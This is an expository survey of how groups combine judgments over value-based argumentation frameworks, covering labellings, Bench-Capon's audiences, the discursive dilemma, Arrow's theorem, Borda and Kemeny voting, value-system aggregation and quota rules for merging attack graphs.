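# Aggregating the judgments of several audiences over a shared argumentation framework

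## Arguments, values and the problem of a group verdict

Formal argumentation is a field on the border of logic and computer science. Its practitioners model a dispute as a set of arguments and the attacks between them, then work out which arguments a reasonable person can accept. Value-based argumentation covers disputes over what to do, where people often agree on what the arguments are and how they conflict, but disagree about what matters most. For example, two people who rank equality and enterprise in opposite orders can take opposite sides on a tax rise without either having made a mistake.

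Such people sometimes have to reach a single verdict together, for example as a jury, a company board or a family deciding on a parent's care. Combining many views into one is the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions. A fair part of that theory consists of proofs that no method can have every desirable property, and some of those proofs also apply to disputes over values.

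### Frameworks and labellings

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out the model that most later work builds on. An *argumentation framework* is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R, the attack relation, is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. If (p, q) is in R, then p attacks q. The framework can be drawn as a directed graph, with an arrow from each attacker to its target. Dung deliberately left out the arguments' premises, wording and sources, so only the attacks between arguments matter.

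Dung's opening example is an argument between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that negotiation is impossible because the other government does not recognise theirs. The second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, and neither side is ahead yet. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which attacks the reply. Nobody answers this last argument, so it is accepted and the reply is rejected. The original complaint is then accepted too, because the reply was its only attacker.

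Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* (2006), restated this kind of reasoning with three labels: *in* (accepted), *out* (rejected) and *undecided*. A labelling gives every argument one of the three. It is a *complete labelling* if it meets two conditions at every argument:

- the argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out;
- the argument is out exactly when at least one of its attackers is in.

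An argument without attackers is therefore in, since no attacker has to be out first. An argument is undecided when none of its attackers is in and at least one is undecided. Dung had worked with *extensions*, sets of arguments that a person can accept together under a given standard. Caminada showed that the in-arguments of each complete labelling form one of Dung's complete extensions, and that every complete extension arises this way. Caminada reads a complete labelling as a subjective but reasonable position, which others may disagree with but cannot show to be internally inconsistent.

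One framework can allow several such positions. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014) uses a murder case as an example. Evidence that the suspect was at a party and evidence that the suspect was at the crime scene attack each other, and the crime-scene evidence also attacks the presumption of innocence. This framework has three complete labellings. In the first, the party evidence and the presumption of innocence are in and the crime-scene evidence is out. In the second, the crime-scene evidence is in and the other two are out. In the third, all three are undecided.

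The *grounded labelling* is the complete labelling with the smallest set of in-arguments, and every framework has exactly one. In the murder case, it leaves every argument undecided. A complete labelling is a *preferred labelling* if no other complete labelling has all the same in-arguments and at least one more. The murder case has two preferred labellings, one for each way of believing the evidence.

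In *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin describe a simple procedure for finding the grounded labelling. It first labels every unattacked argument "in" and every argument those attack "out". It then labels "in" any argument whose attackers are all "out", labels that argument's targets "out", and repeats this step until nothing changes. Any argument still unlabelled is "undecided". In a finite graph without cycles, the procedure reaches every argument, so there is only one complete labelling, which is both grounded and preferred.

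Cycles cause the trouble. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. If a is in, then b is out, so c is in because b is its only attacker. But c attacks a, so a must be out, which is a contradiction. If a is out, then c must be in, so b must be out, and a must therefore be in, which is also a contradiction. No assignment of in and out works, and the only complete labelling leaves all three arguments undecided.

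### Values, audiences and defeat

Someone with firm views about what matters can still reach a decision in such a case. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* illustrates this with income tax. One party wants a rise because it promotes equality, while the other opposes it because enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept that the other's argument is sound without giving way, because an argument's force also depends on the value it serves. The idea goes back to Chaïm Perelman, a theorist of law and rhetoric, who held that an arguer addresses an audience, often a particular one with its own ranking of values. Bench-Capon's fuller 2003 paper, *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gave audiences a formal place in the model.

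A *value-based framework* is an argumentation framework plus a set V of values and a function val that assigns to each argument the one value it promotes. An *audience* is a ranking of the values from most to least important, without ties. For a given audience, an argument p *defeats* an argument q if p attacks q and the audience does not rank val(q) above val(p). Attacks between arguments with the same value therefore always succeed. Deleting the attacks that are not defeats leaves an ordinary argumentation framework, the audience's *defeat graph*. Deleting an attack does not create one in the opposite direction. *From Contexts to Values* (2026) still starts from these definitions.

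Bench-Capon's main worked case shows what a ranking does. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of hers. Four arguments bear on the matter:

- Necessity: Hal was justified, because a person may use someone else's property to save a life. Its value is life.
- Infringement: violating property rights is wrong. Its value is property, and it attacks necessity.
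- Compensation: if Hal pays Carla back, her rights are intact. Its value is property, and it attacks infringement.
- Poverty: nobody should die for being poor, so Hal may take the insulin even if he cannot pay. Its value is life, and it attacks compensation.

An audience that puts life first keeps the attack of poverty on compensation, so compensation is out. Infringement is then in, because its only attacker is out, but its attack on necessity fails because life outranks property, so necessity is in. An audience that puts property first discards the attack of poverty on compensation, so compensation is in, infringement is out, and necessity is again in. Both audiences find Hal justified, but they disagree about whether he owes Carla anything. Bench-Capon calls an argument such as necessity *objectively acceptable*, meaning that every possible audience accepts it, so some disagreements about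 values do not change the verdict.

In both cases the audience got one definite answer. This holds generally, provided that no cycle of attacks runs entirely through arguments with the same value. Bench-Capon proves this by considering the lowest-ranked value in any cycle of the original graph. Somewhere along the cycle, an argument with that value attacks an argument with a higher-ranked value, so the attack fails and the cycle breaks. The defeat graph therefore has no cycles, and the procedure for the grounded labelling settles every argument. A known ranking thus gives a unique labelling, which can be computed quickly. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) point out in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* that finding what *every* possible audience would accept is much harder, since ten values already allow more than 3.6 million rankings. For a group with a few members,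 only those members' rankings need to be checked.

### A three-member example

The smallest interesting case has three members, three arguments and three values. Argument a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. These attacks form a cycle, so without values all three arguments stay undecided. Argument a promotes value x, b promotes y, and c promotes z. The members agree on all of this and differ only in how they rank x, y and z.

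Member 1 ranks x first, then z, then y. The attack of a on b succeeds because a's value x ranks above b's value y. The attack of b on c fails because c's value z ranks above y, and the attack of c on a fails because x ranks above z. Only the attack of a on b remains, so a and c are in and b is out.

Member 2 ranks y first, then x, then z. The attack of a on b fails because y ranks above x, and the attack of c on a fails because x ranks above z. The attack of b on c succeeds because z ranks last. So a and b are in, and c is out.

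Member 3 ranks z first, then y, then x. The attack of a on b fails because y ranks above x, and the attack of b on c fails because z ranks above y. The attack of c on a succeeds. Here b and c are in and a is out.

| Member | Ranking | a attacks b | b attacks c | c attacks a | In | Out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x > z > y | succeeds | fails | fails | a, c | b |
| 2 | y > x > z | fails | succeeds | fails | a, b | c |
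| 3 | z > y > x | fails | fails | succeeds | b, c | a |

Each argument is accepted by two members and rejected by one, but no ranking of the values allows all three arguments to be accepted together. A successful attack from an argument that is in puts its target out, so if a, b and c were all in, every attack would have to fail. The attack of a on b fails only if y ranks above x, the attack of b on c only if z ranks above y, and the attack of c on a only if x ranks above z. These conditions form a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy all three.

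The other three possible rankings each keep two attacks. With x > y > z, for instance, a defeats b and b defeats c, so a is in, b is out, and c is in because its only attacker is out. This is the same verdict as member 1's. The ranking y > z > x gives member 2's verdict, and z > x > y gives member 3's. The six rankings therefore produce six different defeat graphs but only three labellings.

The example is artificial in one respect, because each argument has its own value, whereas Bench-Capon expects real disputes to involve few values and many arguments, as the case of Hal and Carla does. Kim and colleagues consider frameworks like this one of little interest for a single audience, because the possible verdicts are trivial to work out. Any argument is acceptable to an audience that puts its value first, and no argument with an attacker is acceptable to every audience. The example is convenient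 for studying groups because audiences with different values can disagree about any of its arguments, so whatever agreement the group reaches has to come from the method that combines its members' views.

### The discursive dilemma

Coherent people can form an incoherent group even when no values are involved. The best-known illustration comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2014) uses it to introduce the theory of the same name, which studies how groups can form judgments on logically connected questions. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. They all accept the law, under which the defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

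| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable exactly if both? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's row is consistent, but the bottom row is inconsistent because the court finds a valid contract and a breach, accepts that these two together make the defendant liable, and finds the defendant not liable. The defendant loses if the court votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion, but wins if it votes on the conclusion directly. Kornhauser and Sager saw this as a conflict between two procedures. The philosopher Philip Pettit saw a general problem for any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, and named it the *discursive dilemma*. Pettit and Christian List then added the legal doctrine as a separate question, as in the table,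 which turned the conflict of procedures into a contradiction among the court's judgments.

In value-based argumentation, a member's ranking of the values determines the member's verdicts, roughly as a judge's findings on contract and breach determine the finding on liability. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) draw a similar parallel in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, where a group can combine either its members' rankings or the attacks that follow from them, and the results can conflict.

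Kornhauser and Sager, as Grossi and Pigozzi report, distinguished judgments from preferences by whether a disagreement means that somebody must be wrong. If two judges disagree about whether there was a breach, at least one of them is mistaken, but if two people prefer different things, perhaps neither is. The verdicts of different audiences look like judgments because they are verdicts on arguments, but they differ only because the audiences rank values differently, and Perelman and Bench-Capon would not look for an error in those rankings. Social choice theory offers a defence of majority voting on the ground that, under certain conditions, large groups tend to find the truth. That defence is therefore hard to use here, unless one thinks there is a correct ranking of the values for the group to find.

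### Conditions on a rule, and Arrow's theorem

Defining a good method requires some vocabulary. A *profile* is the list of all members' inputs, whatever their form. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns a profile into one collective result of the same form as the inputs. Four terms describe how such a rule behaves.

*Unanimity* requires the rule to keep whatever all the members agree on. *Independence* requires the group's view on one item to depend only on the members' views on that item. For example, the court's finding on breach should not change because a judge changes their mind about the validity of the contract. *Anonymity* requires the result to stay the same if members swap inputs. A *dictatorship* is a rule whose result always equals the input of one fixed member, whatever the others submit. *Collective rationality*, which is usually added to these conditions, requires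 the group's result to meet the same standard of coherence as each member's input, and the majority's row in the judges' table does not meet it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that these modest demands cannot all be met together. In the version of his theorem for strict rankings, a finite group ranks three or more options, and a rule turns every possible profile of strict rankings into one strict ranking. If the rule satisfies unanimity and independence, it is a dictatorship.

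In this setting an item is a pair of options, so independence means that the group's ranking of p against q depends only on how each member ranks p against q. The result also depends on the number of options and on the condition that the rule handle every profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* notes that the result leaves out only the simplest cases. One of these is a choice between two options, where a majority vote in a group with an odd number of members meets all the conditions.

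This sketch of the proof shows how independence causes the problem. Call a set of members *decisive* if the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does. By unanimity, the whole group is decisive. Take any decisive set with at least two members and split it into two parts, L and M. Let everyone in L rank p > q > r, everyone in M rank q > r > p, and everyone else rank r > p > q. Everyone in L and M ranks q above r, so the group does too. It remains to determine where the group ranks p.

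If the group puts p above r, it sides with L against everybody else, since only L ranks the two that way. If it puts r above p, then q, which is above r, must also be above p, and the group sides with M against everybody else. Either way, one part of the set prevails alone on some pair. By independence, it prevails on that pair in every other profile where the members split the same way. A further step, again using unanimity and the third option, extends its power to all pairs. So every decisive set with two or more members contains a smaller decisive set. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a decisive set with a single member, who is the dictator.

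A dictatorship in a group of two or more violates anonymity, so no rule for ranking three or more values can treat the members alike and satisfy unanimity and independence on every profile. Arrow's theorem is related to the judges' case. Grossi and Pigozzi describe how Franz Dietrich and List derived the theorem for strict rankings from an impossibility result about judgments, by treating "p is better than q" as a proposition to accept or reject.

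### Where the members' views can meet

In a value-based framework, each member's ranking of the values produces a defeat graph, which in turn produces a labelling. A group can combine its members' rankings, defeat graphs or labellings. For all three approaches, Lisowski and colleagues caution that the usual models assume the members share the arguments, the attacks and the assignment of values to arguments, but that people in many real disputes disagree about these as well.

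Combining *rankings* means producing one group ranking of the values, for example with a voting rule, and applying it to the shared framework as though the group were a single audience. Here an item is a pair of values, and Arrow's theorem applies directly when there are three or more values.

Combining *graphs* means taking the members' defeat graphs and deciding, perhaps by majority, which attacks to keep, so each item is a single attack. Lisowski and colleagues give a practical reason for working at this stage, which is that members may be willing to say which attacks they think succeed but prefer to keep their ranking of the values private.

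Combining *labellings* uses only the members' final verdicts, for instance by giving each argument its most popular label. Here an item is a single argument. This method requires the least from the members and also carries the least information. In the three-member example, knowing only that a member accepts a and c does not reveal whether the member's ranking was x > z > y or x > y > z.

Awad and colleagues have every member submit a complete labelling of one shared framework, and they require the group's labelling to be complete on that framework too. This standard of coherence does not carry over directly to the three-member example, where the shared framework is a cycle whose only complete labelling leaves every argument undecided, and no member submits that labelling. Each member's labelling is instead complete on that member's own defeat graph. The corresponding requirement for the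 group is that some ranking of the values produces its labelling, which in this example means two arguments in and one out.

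## Combining the members' value rankings

The most direct way to get one verdict from a group is to combine its members' value rankings. Each member submits a strict ranking, a voting rule combines these into a single strict ranking, and the group applies that ranking to the shared framework as a single audience would. Bench-Capon's result for single audiences then applies to the group, so under the same condition on cycles, every argument is either accepted or rejected.

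Since the group's defeat graph always comes from a ranking, the group can explain its verdict by an order of priorities that a person could hold. Lisowski and colleagues see this as a major advantage over merging the members' defeat graphs, which can produce a graph that fits no ranking. The drawback is that members have to disclose their rankings.

*Social Welfare Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Pu, Luo and colleagues, 2013) is an early proposal of this kind. In Arrow's vocabulary, a social welfare function is a rule that turns individual rankings into a social one, and in formal argumentation, a semantics is a standard for deciding which arguments to accept. According to Lisowski (2018), in *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Pu and colleagues suggested applying preference aggregation to the members' value rankings but did not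 work out how this relates to merging the members' graphs.

### The diesel ban

Lisowski and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a debate about banning diesel cars to reduce air pollution in big cities. It has seven arguments and four values:

- A: Diesel cars should be banned. Its value is environmental responsibility.
- B: Artisans deserve protection and cannot afford to change their cars. Its value is social fairness, and it attacks A.
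- C: Subsidies can pay for artisans' electric cars. Its value is social fairness, and it attacks B.
- D: Electric cars, the likely substitute, need too many new charging stations. Its value is infrastructure efficiency, and it attacks A.
- E: Some charging stations can be built. Its value is infrastructure efficiency, and it attacks D.
- F: There is no money for any additional costs. Its value is economic viability, and it attacks C, E and G.
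- G: Health matters more than the economy, so fighting pollution is worth whatever it costs. Its value is environmental responsibility, and it attacks F.

The example uses the Borda rule to combine three experts' rankings of four values. Each expert gives a value one point for every value they rank below it, so a first place earns three points and a last place none. The totals determine the collective ranking. Economic viability gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points, social fairness 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, environmental responsibility 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, and infrastructure efficiency 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.

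| | Ranking | Arguments in | Ban (A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | economy > infrastructure > fairness > environment | B, D, F | out |
| Expert 2 | economy > environment > fairness > infrastructure | A, B, D, F | in |
| Expert 3 | fairness > environment > economy > infrastructure | A, C, E, G | in |
| Panel | economy > fairness > environment > infrastructure | B, D, F | out |

In the panel's defeat graph, the attack of G on F fails because the economy ranks above the environment. Nothing else attacks F, so F is in, and it defeats C, E and G. With the subsidies (C) out, the artisans' complaint (B) is undefeated, so B is in. B defeats the ban (A) because fairness ranks above the environment, so A is out. The charging-station objection (D) is also in, since E is out, but it does not defeat the ban because infrastructure ranks below the environment. The panel therefore rejects the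 ban because artisans cannot afford new cars and subsidies to help them are unaffordable.

Yet two of the three experts accept the ban. Expert 2 ranks the environment above both fairness and infrastructure, so neither objection to A succeeds. Expert 3 ranks fairness above the environment, so the artisans' complaint counts against the ban, but also ranks fairness above the economy, so the subsidies answer the complaint. The panel agrees with Experts 1 and 3 that fairness outranks the environment, and with Experts 1 and 2 that the economy outranks fairness. Only Expert 1 holds both views, which together lead to rejecting the ban. The judges in the breach-of-contract case faced the same problem, with findings on contract and breach instead of comparisons of values. A majority vote on each pair of values gives the same collective ranking as the Borda rule, so the problem is not due to that rule.

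Under the Borda rule, the group can reject something that every member accepts. For example, a panel might consist of Expert 2 and a colleague who ranks fairness first, then the economy, the environment and infrastructure. The colleague accepts the ban for Expert 3's reason, that subsidies take care of the artisans. The Borda totals are 5 for the economy, 4 for fairness, 3 for the environment and 0 for infrastructure. This is the same collective ranking as before, so the panel rejects the ban even though both members support it. The rule preserves their agreement about values, since both members and the panel rank the economy above the environment. It doesn't always preserve their agreement about arguments, because people can accept the same argument for incompatible reasons.

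Whether this counts against the procedure depends on what the group needs. If the group must publish one coherent set of reasons, it cannot cite both experts' grounds, and the collective ranking at least gives it reasons that fit together. But a group that only has to say yes or no will find it hard to justify to its members a decision that contradicts their unanimous view.

Lisowski's thesis repeats the same debate with a panel that gives more weight to the environment. Two members put environmental responsibility first and the third puts it second, so it tops the Borda count with 8 points to the economy's 5. G's attack on F now succeeds, so F is out, C and E are in, and the panel accepts the ban, as each member would have done alone.

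### Cycles and ties

The diesel experts' majorities happen to be consistent with each other, but those in the three-member example are not. Members 1 and 2 rank x above z, members 1 and 3 rank z above y, and members 2 and 3 rank y above x. A majority vote on each pair of values therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

The Borda rule produces only a tie. Each value comes first for one member, second for another and last for the third, so each gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points. Lisowski and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule to Borda, for instance a fixed order of the values, and here the first value in that order determines the group's verdict. If x is first, the group adopts member 1's verdict, with a and c in. If y is first, it adopts member 2's, and if z is first, member 3's.

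Switching to another voting rule will not help if that rule treats all members alike and all values alike. Replacing x by y, y by z and z by x throughout the three rankings turns member 1's ranking into member 2's, member 2's into member 3's, and member 3's into member 1's, so the group still has the same three rankings. The collective ranking would therefore have to stay the same under the replacement, but every strict ranking of three values changes. Any such rule must report a tie or use information from outside the members' rankings.

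The group could accept the tie. Lisowski's thesis allows audiences to rank values as equal, and keeps the definition under which an attack fails only if the target's value ranks higher than the attacker's. If x, y and z are tied, no attack fails, so the defeat graph is the original cycle and all three arguments are undecided, as they were before anyone ranked the values.

### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

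No voting rule for three or more values can meet all of Arrow's conditions. Pairwise majority voting in a group with an odd number of members satisfies unanimity, independence and anonymity, but for some combinations of members' rankings it produces no group ranking. A group that wants a ranking every time has to give up one of the other conditions.

Unanimity is hard to give up, because a rule without it could rank property above life for a group whose members all rank life above property. A dictatorship is workable, since groups sometimes leave a decision to a chair, but it doesn't combine the members' rankings. The remaining condition is independence, which most practical voting rules give up. The Borda count does, because a value's total depends on its place in each member's whole ranking.

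The *Kemeny rule*, named for the mathematician John Kemeny, gives up independence in a different way. It compares each possible collective ranking with every member's ranking, counts the pairs of values that the two order differently, and picks the ranking with the lowest total. When the pairwise majorities form a ranking, as on the diesel panel, the rule picks that ranking. When they form a cycle, it has to overrule at least one majority. In the three-member example, each member's own ranking totals four disagreements and the other three rankings total five each, so the members' own rankings tie. The rule is slow to compute when there are many values, but four values have only 24 rankings to check.

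Another way out is to stop requiring the method to handle every profile. Suppose the values lie along a line, the same for everyone, and each member has a favourite and, on each side of it, ranks values lower the farther they lie from it. Such rankings are *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that with an odd number of members and single-peaked rankings, pairwise majorities never form a cycle. For three values, the condition means that there is some value nobody ranks last. The three-member example fails it, since y, z and x each come last for someone. The diesel panel also fails it, since the economy, fairness and the environment each come below the other two for one expert. Its majorities still form no cycle, so single-peaked rankings are sufficient to prevent one but not necessary.

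A group would be unwise to assume that its members' value rankings are single-peaked, because life, property and fairness, unlike tax rates and spending levels, have no obvious order along a line.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports two broad conclusions drawn from the theorem. The political scientist William Riker read it as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. Others, above all the economist Amartya Sen, concluded that rankings alone carry too little information for a satisfactory social choice. Sen's point also applies to audiences, because a ranking records that a member puts equality above enterprise but not by how much.

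### When the ranking matters and the graph does not

In value-based argumentation, a member's ranking affects that member's verdicts only through the attacks it blocks, and two different rankings can block exactly the same attacks. A voting rule that does not satisfy independence may still treat those rankings differently.

Suppose arguments a and b attack each other, a promotes value x and b promotes value y. Another argument, which neither attacks nor is attacked, promotes a third value, z. In a group of five, three members rank x > y > z, so for them a defeats b. The other two rank y > x > z, so for them b defeats a. Under the Borda count, x gets 8 points, y gets 7 and z gets none, so the group accepts a and rejects b.

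If those two members instead rank y > z > x, they still put y above x, so b still defeats a for them and no member's defeat graph changes. But x loses two points to z, which brings the totals to 6 for x and 7 for y. The group now accepts b and rejects a because two members moved z above x, even though z plays no part in the dispute.

Lisowski and colleagues call a voting rule *interpretation independent* if, whenever two profiles of rankings give each member the same defeat graph in a given framework, the rule gives the group the same defeat graph for both profiles. They prove that a rule has this property exactly when it satisfies independence.

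One half of the proof assumes that the rule satisfies independence. An attack between arguments with different values succeeds for a member exactly when that member ranks the attacker's value above the target's, so each member's defeat graph shows how that member orders the two values. If two profiles produce the same defeat graph for each member, every member orders the two values the same way in both. By independence, the group does too, so the attack succeeds for the group in both profiles or in neither. Attacks between arguments with the same value always succeed, so the group's defeat graph is the same in both profiles.

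The other half generalises the five-member example. If a rule violates independence, then for some values v and w there are two profiles in which each member orders v and w the same way, but the group ranks v above w in one profile and w above v in the other. In a framework where the only attacks are between an argument for v and an argument for w, which attack each other, each member's graph is the same under both profiles, but the group's graph is reversed.

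Arrow's theorem therefore implies that a unanimous rule for three or more values is interpretation independent only if it is a dictatorship. Lisowski and colleagues conclude that no other unanimous rule for voting on values corresponds to a rule for combining defeat graphs, because the members' graphs do not always contain enough information to determine the outcome.

The Kemeny rule ranks x above y in both versions of the five-member example, because x beats y by three votes to two and the majorities form no cycle. With seven members, however, moving z can change how the rule orders x and y. Suppose two members rank x > y > z, two rank z > x > y, and three rank y > z > x. The majorities are four to three for x over y, five to two for y over z, and five to two for z over x. The Kemeny rule minimizes disagreement with the members' rankings, so it breaks this cycle by overruling the narrowest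 majority and puts y above x. If all seven members move z to the bottom without changing their order of x and y, there is no cycle and the rule puts x above y. This change again reverses the verdict in the framework where only a and b conflict.

The problem also occurs on the diesel panel, where the arguments involve every value. No attack there connects an argument for fairness with one for infrastructure. Expert 2 ranks these two values last, with fairness ahead, and could swap them without changing any attack in that expert's graph. After the swap, fairness and the environment tie on 4 points. Lisowski and colleagues break ties with a fixed order that puts the environment first, so the attack of B on A now fails, and the panel accepts the ban it had rejected. Expert 1 could also swap the two values without changing their own graph, so four profiles of rankings fit the experts' three graphs.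 In all but the one where only Expert 2 swaps, fairness stays ahead of the environment and the panel rejects the ban.

A defender of Borda can argue that the place of z carries information. Someone who ranks y > z > x may think x is much less important than y, while someone who ranks y > x > z may find the two close, and it is reasonable to want a rule that takes this difference into account. But counting the values in between is a crude way to measure it, since the count depends on which values happen to be on the list. It also gives members a reason to misreport where they put a value they have no stake in. Removing values that no conflict involves before anybody votes solves the problem in the five-member example but not in the diesel panel.

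Lisowski and colleagues identify two kinds of framework in which the difficulty cannot arise. One is any framework with at most two values. If an argument with one value attacks an argument with the other, each member's ranking can be inferred from their defeat graph. Otherwise, all attacks are between arguments with the same value, and every member has the same defeat graph regardless of ranking.

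The other is a framework in which every pair of values has at least one attack between an argument for one and an argument for the other. Whether that attack succeeds shows how the member orders the pair, so the whole ranking can be read off the defeat graph. The condition is also necessary, because if a pair has no such attack, two rankings that differ only in how they order that pair at the bottom produce the same graph. The three-member example meets the condition, so its six rankings gave six different graphs, but this doesn't resolve its tie. The diesel debate has attacks across five of its six pairs and lacks only one between an infrastructure argument and a fairness argument. The number of pairs that need an attack grows quickly with the number of values, reaching 45 for ten values.

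All of this assumes strict rankings. Lisowski's thesis also lets members treat values as equal or leave them uncompared, and then even an independent rule can fail the test. Suppose an argument for v attacks an argument for w, and a group of two members holds one value to be at least as important as another exactly when both members do. The first member ranks w above v, so the attack fails for that member. It succeeds for the second, who either thinks v and w are equally important or has no view on how they compare. The members' graphs are the same in either case, but the group's graph depends on which case holds. If the second member thinks the values are equal, both members hold w to be at least as important as v, so the group ranks w higher and the attack fails. If the second member has no view, neither does the group, and the attack succeeds.

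### Combining whole value systems

A separate line of research takes up Sen's demand for richer information. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) and *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) combine people's *value systems*. In the 2024 version, a value system consists of a set of values, a set of options, a person's view of how far each option promotes or demotes each value, and that person's preferences over the values. These views matter because people who share a value may apply it differently. At a funeral, for example, wearing black shows respect in some cultures and wearing white does in others. A value-based framework requires the members to agree on which argument promotes which value, so this approach drops an assumption that the diesel panel needed.

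The method looks for the collective value system that lies closest to the members' own. For rankings, let Rᵢ(j) be the position of value j in member i's ranking, R(j) its position in the collective one, and wᵢ the weight of member i. The collective positions are those that minimise

(Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ |Rᵢ(j) − R(j)|^p)^(1/p),

where p is a number from 1 upwards that sets how heavily large disagreements count. With p = 1 and equal weights, the best position for a value is the median of the members' positions. Lera-Leri and colleagues call this the utilitarian case. With p = 2 it is the average. As p grows, the members farthest from the rest pull harder, until at p = ∞ only the largest disagreement counts and the weights drop out. They call this the egalitarian case. Statisticians know the problem as ℓp-regression, and standard algorithms solve it for any p.

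When members submit strict rankings and count equally, ordering the values by average position is equivalent to the Borda rule. The case p = 2 therefore has the same sensitivity to uninvolved values, and in the five-member example it switches from x to y just as Borda does. The median avoids this switch because x has a median position of first in both versions. In the three-member example, no choice of p separates the values, because each occupies each position once and all three end up in second place.

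Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on two datasets. One came from a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, where participants divided 100 points among six policies and gave written reasons. Earlier work had used the points and reasons to estimate how 795 participants ranked five values. The other dataset was the European Values Study, a survey from which Lera-Leri and colleagues built value systems for 34 countries. The table gives each value's position in the collective Dutch ranking, where 1 is the top. For Europe, it gives the collective preference for religiosity over permissiveness, where anything above 0.5 favours religiosity.

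| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Other three values | Religiosity, equal weights | Religiosity, weighted by population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90–2.91 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.94–2.96 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.580 | 0.580 |

In the Dutch data, the egalitarian result ties all five values. This happens whenever each value is ranked first by one participant and last by another, as one would expect among 795 people, because the midpoint of first and fifth is third. With all values tied, a value-based framework would keep every attack, so the values would not settle any conflict between arguments. The utilitarian and egalitarian results also both lose the information about which values matter for which policies. The strongest link, made by 45.2% of participants,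 was between leadership and the policy of letting the municipality take the lead. Since no link reached 50%, the utilitarian result contains none. The egalitarian result gives every possible link a strength of 0.5.

Weighted by population, Europe prefers permissiveness at p = 1 and p = 2, but religiosity from p = 3 upwards. At p = ∞ the result of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, so these two countries determine the European position and Germany's population has no effect. The inputs are rough, because the method takes a country's preference for religiosity to be the share of its citizens who consider religion important and counts everyone else as preferring permissiveness. But the reversal does not depend on this simplification. With only two values, Arrow's theorem does not apply and no cycle is possible, but the collective order still depends on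 a parameter that somebody has to choose.

The same p can also have different effects on different data. Lera-Leri and colleagues looked for the p whose result is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes, and found it near 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. They advise decision-makers to plot these distances before choosing a principle. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) extends the method to several principles at once. For instance, if three groups back three different principles, each principle can be weighted in proportion to the size of the group backing it. Members then don't have to agree on one p, but they still need a rule for weighting the principles.

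Other researchers doubt that a group should have a single value system. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, argue that people may cluster around several positions, so a single consensus may represent nobody. Their method lets each person say how far they are willing to move, and forms separate agreements among people who are close enough. On the same Dutch consultation and on European survey data, it gave individuals substantially higher utility, by its own measure, than existing methods did. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes a society by one shared understanding of what the values mean and several rankings of their importance, with each person assigned to one ranking. Several agreements will naturally fit people better than one, but a city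 deciding whether to ban diesel cars still has to make a single decision for everyone.

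## Merging the members' attack graphs

A group can also merge its members' defeat graphs and derive its verdict from the merged graph, so that nobody has to disclose a value ranking.

Sharing graphs often gives members less privacy than it seems to. Anyone who knows the framework can work out a member's whole ranking from their graph in the three-member example, and most of an expert's ranking in the diesel debate. Members reveal less when the framework has many values and few attacks between them.

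Merging graphs also works when the disagreement has nothing to do with values. Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic (2019), in *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks*, consider groups whose members receive the same information and accept each other's arguments, but disagree about whether one argument attacks another. Most research on merging takes the members' graphs as given. Its theorems therefore cover graphs that no value ranking would produce, and working out which theorems carry over to value-based debates takes some care.

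### Quota rules

The simplest way to merge graphs is to count votes on each attack. A *quota rule* with quota q keeps an attack if at least q of the n members accept it. Chen and Endriss (2019), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, call the rule with q = 1 the *nomination rule*, because one member is enough to put an attack in the group's graph. The *unanimity rule* has q = n. The *strict majority rule* keeps the attacks that more than half the members accept.

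All quota rules satisfy unanimity, independence and anonymity, where an item is now a single attack. They also satisfy three further conditions:

- *Neutrality*: two attacks with the same supporters get the same treatment.
- *Monotonicity*: extra support never removes an attack from the group's graph.
- *Groundedness*: every attack in the group's graph has at least one supporter. Despite its name, this has nothing to do with the grounded labelling.

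Quota rules are the only rules that meet all six conditions, by a result that Dietrich and List first proved for judgments.

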